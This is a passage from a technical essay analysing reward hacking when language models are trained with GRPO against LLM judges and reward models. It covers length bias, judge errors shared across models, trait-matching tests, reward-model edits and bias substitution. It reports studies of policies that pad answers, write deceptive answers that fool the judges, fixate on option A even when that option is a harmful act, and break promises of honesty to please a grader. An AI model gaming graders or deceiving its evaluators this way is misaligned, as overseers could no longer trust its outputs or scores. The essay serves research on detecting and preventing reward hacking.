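*Rubric Dropout* shows a clearer reversal. It also comes from Scale AI and uses gpt-4o-mini as the training judge and the same collection of rubrics, so it isn't an independent replication. The policy was the newer Qwen3-8B and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the policy on prompts outside its training data: the hardest HealthBench questions for the medical run and ResearchQA questions for the science run.

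In the medical run, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The gold score then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score peaked at 67.5 per cent near step 200 and had fallen by almost 22 points at step 600. By then, every science answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and lists of placeholders.

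The proposed remedy leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A template that satisfies "well-organized" earns credit only on the steps that include that criterion. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The table compares ordinary training with runs that dropped about half the criteria.

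| Questions | Rubric in training | Peak gold score | Gold score, steps 400–600 | Gap to proxy score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Full | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medical | Half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science | Full | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | Half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline, but the science policy still lost about 16 points from its peak. The medical gain of 2 points could be due to chance, since two medical runs of a smaller policy with identical dropout settings differed by 3.1 points. They averaged 26.2 and 23.1 per cent late in training, compared with 23.2 per cent for the run without dropout. The 7-point gain on science is more convincing, though it too rests on one run per condition. Dropping similarly worded criteria together helped a little more, raising the late gold score of the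 8-billion-parameter policy by a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science.

The result doesn't show which route the bias took. *Rubric Dropout* shows that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping criteria at random adds noise to the update without changing its average direction. The noise is largest when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion, so dropout should slow the learning of shortcuts that satisfy one criterion. But if the judge scores long answers higher on nearly every criterion, the policy would still be rewarded for length on any random subset.

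### Why a fixed bias can bend a curve

*Rubric Dropout* takes the divergence between the proxy and gold curves as evidence of hacking. It argues that judge bias can't explain the divergence, because a fixed bias would shift a judge's curve up or down by a constant and couldn't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises.

This holds if the judge adds the same bonus to every answer. It fails if the judge has a fixed preference *per unit* of some trait. Let b_T and b_H be the premiums that the training judge and the held-out judge give for a trait f, such as length. In the three-part score from the start, the average gap between the judges is

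$$\overline{s_T} - \overline{s_H} = (b_T - b_H)\,\overline{f} + \overline{e_T} - \overline{e_H}$$

where a bar means an average over the policy's answers. Both premiums can stay exactly the same throughout training, but if the answers grow longer, the first term grows with them.

In this invented example, answers lengthen from 200 to 1,600 words while their true quality rises from 50 to 58 points and then stays there. No judge makes rare errors. The training judge adds 2 points to an answer's score for every 100 words.

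| Answer length | True quality | Training judge (+2 per 100 words) | Judge with a constant bonus of 10 | Held-out judge that likes length (+1 per 100 words) | Held-out judge that dislikes length (−1 per 100 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 50 | 54 | 60 | 52 | 48 |
| 400 words | 56 | 64 | 66 | 60 | 52 |
| 800 words | 58 | 74 | 68 | 66 | 50 |
| 1,600 words | 58 | 90 | 68 | 74 | 42 |

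The judge with a constant bonus stays 10 points above true quality. The training judge starts 4 points above true quality and ends 32 points above it, though its bias never changes. The score from the held-out judge that penalizes length rises, peaks and falls while the training score climbs. *Rubric Dropout* treats this pattern as a sign of hacking, but here the answers never get worse. The score from the held-out judge that rewards length rises steadily, even during the final doubling in length, which doesn't improve the answers.

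*Rubric Dropout* partly concedes this, noting that the divergence could also come from a gold judge whose errors change with the policy. Its conclusions hold if the judge's bias is constant, but not if the bias depends on the answers. In these runs, a bias against long answers seems unlikely to explain the whole divergence, and the most plausible reading is that quality really fell. The judge decided one criterion at a time whether an answer met it, which leaves less room for a general bias against length, and the late science answers contained placeholders in place of content.

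Even a real fall in quality doesn't show that training found rare outputs. Training raises the total score, so it favours a longer answer whenever the grader's preference for length adds more points than the drop in quality removes. If another 100 words add 2 points for length and lose 1 point for accuracy, the policy will keep adding them. Scores from a neutral held-out judge would then correctly fall, but an ordinary preference for length would account for the entire decline. Diverging curves show that training is rewarding something other than quality, but they don't separate b·f from e. In CHERRL, the researchers could attribute the gap to a particular trait only because they had added the bonus themselves.

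### Preferences that the judges share

A preference that both judges share doesn't show up in the gap between their scores, as with Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold models. Using judges from different companies doesn't prevent this if they all follow the same rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. Using the rubric, the three panel models preferred its answers to the untrained policy's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4 per cent. Leaving out ties, the majority preferred the trained policy with the rubric but the untrained policy without it on 304 of 432 prompts.

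The ratings given without the rubric suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. A longer answer has more chances to meet criteria of the first kind, so any judge that applies these rubrics correctly will tend to favour longer answers. This looks more like inheritance than exploitation, since the policy learned a preference built into the reward.

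The judges without the rubric aren't neutral either, because they are told to favour conciseness and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. They are somewhat like the length-averse judge in the invented example. Rerunning the comparison without those instructions would show how much of the reversal they caused. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 per cent of their weight to what an answer should avoid. Excluding ties, rubric-based judges preferred the trained policy on 68 per cent of prompts, and rubric-free judges preferred the untrained one on 57 per cent.

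Judges also share errors that no rubric asks for. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs with known labels. Each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

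$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which here gives about 1.4 instead of 3.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels. If 4 per cent of the labels are wrong, three accurate judges will all be marked wrong on those pairs for answering correctly. If each judge also makes independent mistakes on 4 per cent of pairs, the apparent correlation between their errors is about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed their estimate for ten smaller judges, but those judges were much less accurate, so label errors would matter less for them.

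Sources disagree on how much a judge's developer affects whether it shares errors with other judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found more correlation among their most accurate judges, but judges from different developers were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40). Differences in ability reduced correlation more than differences in developer did. The error correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

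Shared errors don't always favour the policy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a cheaper kind of automatic judge, and found that the judges agreed with one another more than with human labels and tended to score below the human raters. Such shared strictness would raise the exploitation rate by making correct credits look exploited. Shared leniency would hide exploitation, because one lenient panel member can prevent a unanimous rejection. One member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel comes from OpenAI, as do both training judges, and *Preference Leakage* shows, through its results on related judges, why that could matter.

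Judges can also share the error e on outputs that people would easily recognize as bad. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against judges that had learned from a gold judge's reasoning. These policies wrote deceptive answers that both the gold judge and GPT-4.1 scored very highly. When the training judges didn't reason before scoring, the gold judge's scores fell in the usual way. A developer who saw only the score curves would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

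### What human grading adds

People can provide a check that doesn't depend on language models, but only if they grade the relevant answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments in each domain. They used macro-F1, which averages an accuracy measure over the criteria that the experts marked as met and those they marked as not met. The judges on the panel scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 on medical questions and 80.1 on science, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5.

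By the experts' standard, the strong training judge was about as accurate as the panel, so we can't assume the panel is right when it rejects 15 to 28 per cent of that judge's new credits. The weak judge was only 3 to 7 points less accurate than the panel members, yet it produced seven times as many rejected credits in training. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is evidently a poor guide to how a judge will perform once a policy has trained against it.

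The experts had graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained policies. A judge can agree with people on ordinary answers and still overrate whatever the policy learns to write. Agreement can also drop without a change of policy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge tuned on 15 software directories until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them 51.9 per cent of the time.

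Scoring against an answer key avoids disagreements about taste, but its errors can also change with the policy. Wang used a program to extract the final number from each solution. As training continued, some policies stopped marking their final answers in the expected way. Among 300 accepted answers from those runs that the program had counted as wrong, it had misread 17, and 12 of those came from the same combination of policy and judge.

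A fairly small amount of human grading would help most if it covered the disputed cases. Experts could grade 200 newly credited criteria from an early checkpoint and 200 from a late one, without knowing which was which or what the judges had decided. If the true exploitation rates were 39 and 65 per cent, these samples would be large enough to confirm the rise, because the 26-point difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, or somewhat more if several criteria came from the same answer. The same experts could also say which whole answer they prefer without seeing the rubric, which would show whether the criteria reward padding that people don't want.

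## Matching outputs and changing the grader as tests

Diverging judge scores can't separate rare errors from a steady premium for length. Comparing answers of the same length helps to tell them apart.

### Trait matching

One proposed test, which could be called *trait matching*, compares how much the training grader overrates the trained policy's answers with how much it overrates base-policy answers of the same length and format. Overrating is the training grader's score minus the gold score, or b·f + e in the three-part score. Answers with the same f have the same b·f, so any difference in overrating must come from e. If the gold score comes from a held-out judge with its own consistent bias toward length, that bias cancels out because it affects both sets of answers equally. Equal overrating therefore suggests amplification, and greater overrating of the trained policy's answers suggests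 exploitation.

Suppose the developer sorts answers into categories g. Let π₀(g) and π(g) be each category's share before and after training, and o₀(g) and o(g) the average overrating within it. The rise in average overrating then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar o - \bar o_0 = \sum_g \big[\pi(g)-\pi_0(g)\big]\,o_0(g) \;+\; \sum_g \pi(g)\,\big[o(g)-o_0(g)\big]$$

The first sum is what the change in frequencies would have caused if the grader had treated the answers in each category as before. The second is the excess. Demographers use the same arithmetic to compare death rates in populations with different mixes of ages. This arithmetic also resembles the division of KL by trait, but it measures points of undeserved score instead of nats.

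In this invented example, two training runs lengthen the answers by the same amount.

| Answers | Share before | Share after, both runs | Overrating before | Overrating after, run A | Overrating after, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 5% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 25% | 25% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Long | 5% | 70% | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Average | | | 3.1 | 7.65 | 14.9 |

In run A, average overrating rises by 4.55 points, entirely because long answers became common. In run B it rises by 11.8 points, of which 4.55 come from the same change in length and the other 7.25 are excess. The long answers in run B apparently contain something that ordinary long answers don't, and the grader overrates it.

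The test needs a lot of base-policy samples. If 4.2 per cent of base answers reach the cap, as in the medical example, collecting 200 such answers takes almost 5,000 samples. The base samples should come from the same prompts as the trained policy's answers, since some questions may invite both longer answers and larger grading errors. Some trained answers may have no match among the base samples. The developer can't compute an excess for these, but the lack of a match suggests that they are new.

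The main weakness of matching is that it can miss traits the developer hasn't measured. Suppose the long answers in run B also sound more confident, and the grader has always given ten extra points for confidence. The excess on long answers then comes from an ordinary preference for a second trait, and matching on confidence would remove it. No list of traits is complete, so an excess is only provisional evidence of exploitation. Matching on more traits can also hide exploitation. If the developer matches on "claims to meet every criterion", and the few base answers that make this claim are equally overrated, the excess disappears even if the claim had a base rate of one in a million. The developer should therefore check base rates as well as the excess.

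A stricter version of the test also matches answers on the grader's score, because selecting by score alone wouldn't change the mix of answers at each score, even in traits that nobody measured. If the base policy's long answers that score nine deserve a seven on average, but the trained policy's deserve only a four, training did more than select answers by score. This doesn't prove exploitation, because real network updates may spread a common trait more crudely than selection would.

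### Removing the bias and retraining

A developer can also change the grader, train again from the same starting point and see whether the behaviour disappears. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited specific preferences out of existing reward models. *Rubric Dropout* also changed the reward, but it left out criteria at random.

Such a model turns an answer into a list of numbers h, its internal representation, and multiplies them by a list of weights w to get the score. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained detectors for seven traits: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each trait they computed C, the direction in which h changes along with the trait in ordinary preference data. They then edited only the weights:

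$$w' = w - t\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

The edit multiplies the score's covariance with the detected trait by 1 − t, so the covariance is zero at t = 1 and, at t = 1.5, half its original size with the opposite sign. For each trait, the researchers chose the t that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. The full method selects and combines up to four edits for each new dataset without using any of that dataset's preference labels.

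RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model used for the training runs, had a strong bias before it was edited. The test set was 1,000 pairs in which people had rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times longer than the other and at least as heavily formatted. The original model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred in 20.3 per cent of these pairs, and the edited model did so in 56.1 per cent.

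They then trained two policies with GRPO, each once with the original weights and once with the edited ones. The paired runs had the same initial policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in the editing or training, rated answers to 100 new prompts. It was told to score quality from 1 to 10 without rewarding style and, in a separate instruction, to judge whether the answer was needlessly verbose or sycophantic.

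| Policy | Reward model in training | Quality | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

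Training with the original reward model added 57 words to Qwen's answers, and training with the edited one added 11, so the edit prevented about four fifths of the growth. It did so without lowering judged quality. The sycophancy figures are less certain because, for Qwen, they rest on eight answers versus four. The edit also covers several traits at once, so the runs don't show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

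The pairing matters because GRPO can lengthen answers by itself. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces this to the way the algorithm divides an answer's advantage among its tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages the longer answer less. Both runs in a pair share this effect, so the difference between them comes from the reward model. The 11 words that remained after the edit may come partly from the algorithm.

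These results favour inheritance or amplification. Liu, Miao and colleagues estimated the edits from ordinary answers, so the edits act on b, the steady premium. If errors on rare answers had caused the extra words, we would have little reason to expect these edits to remove them. However, the same weights score every answer, so the edits also lower the scores of strange outputs that share these traits. A behaviour's disappearance therefore shows that the reward model's response to certain features caused it, but not how rare the behaviour was beforehand.

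Best-of-n avoids this problem because every candidate comes from the unchanged policy. Given the same 256 answers per prompt, the original reward model picked Qwen answers that averaged 265 words, and the edited one picked answers that averaged 228. For Llama the averages were 267 and 225. Quality was nearly the same in both comparisons. Only selection among existing answers can explain these differences, so a reward model's preference can affect answer length without new outputs. This doesn't show that GRPO worked the same way. Testing that would require comparing the lengths from both methods on the same prompts, which the published averages don't seem to allow. Qwen averaged 274 words before GRPO but 246 when the original reward model picked the best of 16, so the prompts or the sampling settings probably differed.

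### Where the pressure goes

If a trait disappears after a repair, the policy may have shifted to another trait that the grader overrates. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

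As the penalty rose, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer, accuracy dropped from 56 to 41 per cent. The model's stated confidence rose from an average of 0.80 to 0.84 but became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent.

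In the runs without a length penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the level of the untrained model. This control is important because GRPO can also produce overconfidence, which Lamparth and colleagues could otherwise have blamed on the length penalty. In experiments on synthetic data, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found an average gap of 0.239 between stated confidence and actual accuracy when GRPO divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, and 0.002 when it didn't. Accuracy was 75.1 per cent either way.

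They interpret the result as optimization pressure shifting from length to confidence. A length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged text as confident. This is plausible, but stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence seems to come from the extra wrong answers. Shorter answers may leave less room to work out the facts. Distinguishing the two explanations would require penalizing both length and confidence and checking whether accuracy recovers.

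Either way, the result makes other successful repairs look less certain. The length penalty in the medical run at the start didn't lower the benchmark score, but that score doesn't show whether some other trait grew. In *BIASREDUCER*, the evaluator also rated unsupported confidence, which is the trait to check, but the results tables give no figures for it. The quality rating did take calibration into account, which is somewhat reassuring.

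#### Why a test before training can miss this

Developers usually check a repaired grader on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the *audit distribution*. They prove that developers cannot reliably distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one using any score computed on such a set, even if they know the true quality of every answer in it.

Their proof uses answers with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The grader adds up all three, and the repair removes length. On the audit set, the features are uncorrelated and normally distributed. The four cases have the same audit set, grader, repair and true quality, so every score on the audit set is identical. Only the base policy differs. With a KL penalty of strength λ, removing length changes the trained policy's average for each other feature j by

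$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_j}{\lambda}$$

where ρ_j is the correlation between length and that feature *in the base policy's answers*. At λ = 1, with a small positive correlation of 0.1 in the third case, the four cases are as follows.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
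| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last case, the base policy's longer answers are also its better ones, so the grader's bias toward length was improving quality, and removing it makes the answers worse. The audit set can't show this because length and quality are unrelated there.

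The definition of substitution covers any change in another unwanted trait when quality doesn't improve, including a decrease such as the fall in confidence shown in the table. A length penalty would instead raise confidence if the base policy's longer answers were less confident, which fits what happened in the GRPO runs. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others. By the same reasoning, a length penalty might increase sycophancy, but the GRPO runs showed no significant change. This suggests that correlations in existing outputs don't reliably predict the effects of training.

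Tests of published repairs show the same gap between the audit and the policy. One method adjusts scores after training to remove their correlation with length. Across all prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. But a grader in best-of-n compares only answers to the *same* prompt, and within prompts, all four of the strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the adjustment. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers. *BIASREDUCER* could in principle overshoot too, since its length edit had t = 1.5 for one reward model, though not the one in the training runs.

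The proof also limits what a developer can diagnose before training. Good results on labelled pairs show that a repair worked on those pairs, but not what a policy will learn from the repaired grader. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the grader in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two base policies of different origins, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs. They also prove that the outputs of the policies trained before and after the repair are enough to separate the four cases. This result follows almost directly from how they define the cases. Applying it requires knowing the true quality of the outputs and having a complete list of unwanted traits, a difficulty that trait matching shares.

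The exception is when the audit answers are samples from the base policy and the developer knows λ. The developer can then weight each answer by exp(s/λ) and use the weighted averages to estimate, before any training, what the ideal trained policy would write. The estimate is unreliable when that policy concentrates on answers the base policy rarely produces, because the audit set may contain none of them. Reweighting can therefore predict amplification but will tend to miss exploitation.

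### Whether the behaviour follows the grader

After training, the policy no longer receives scores, so changing the actual grader has no effect on it. The behaviour may be a fixed habit, or it may depend on what the policy has learned about graders and change when that changes.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) gives a clear example of a habit. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used GRPO to train small models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at option A. They trained a second set of models on the same questions with the options shuffled. They then tested the models on new questions with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 33 per cent of the time after training on shuffled options, with 67 per cent accuracy. After training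 with the answer always at A, it chose A 99 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was 26 per cent. Some larger Qwen models kept high accuracy after the same biased training.

The reward was correct for every training question, so no grader overrated anything, and this isn't exploitation as the three-part score defines it. Choosing A, the first option, was also common from the start. The reward didn't distinguish between solving the problem and choosing A. Some models kept solving the problems anyway. In 19 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the reasoning contained the correct number but the model chose the wrong option.

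The habit of choosing A carried over to questions unlike those in training. On 50 MMLU questions, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent for the ordinary ones. Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful act and honest work. One biased model chose the harmful act in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, so the model was following the option's position, not its content. This result came from a single prompt, and the MMLU test was also small.

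Correcting the training data didn't reliably remove the habit. After 200 more steps with shuffled options, some models recovered on mathematics, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84 per cent of the MMLU questions. One likely reason is that when a policy chooses A 99 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight answers contain another choice, so the new reward can rarely favour one choice over another.

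If a developer repairs the grader but keeps training the already biased policy, the trait may persist even if the original grader caused it. A test that changes the grader should therefore start again from the base policy, as the paired runs in *BIASREDUCER* did.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the other possibility, that behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, then compared the copies' behaviour. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the two preferences are swapped. They used documents because a model might disbelieve such a claim in its prompt, or recognize it as a test.

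The models came from one of OpenAI's training runs for o3, a reasoning model, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. If the model had followed the leadership's wishes, it would have broken the promise more often when the grader rewarded honesty. On 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, while choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

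Højmark and colleagues call this sensitivity *reward-seeking*. They found that versions of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning to exploit graders may therefore make a model more sensitive to graders' preferences.

But exploitation doesn't require reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing the reward process internally. Such a model may keep using an overrated phrase regardless of what it believes about the grader. A policy can also aim at the grader's approval without exploiting the grader, if the grader is accurate and so has no errors to exploit.

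The same method could test a policy that writes long answers. One copy would train on documents saying that graders reward length, and the other on documents saying that they reward brevity. If both copies wrote equally long answers, length would probably be a habit, as option A was for the small models. If their answers differed in length, the policy would be adjusting to what it had learned graders reward. Neither result would show whether training had originally selected long answers that the base policy already wrote or found a new kind of long answer that the grader overrates.
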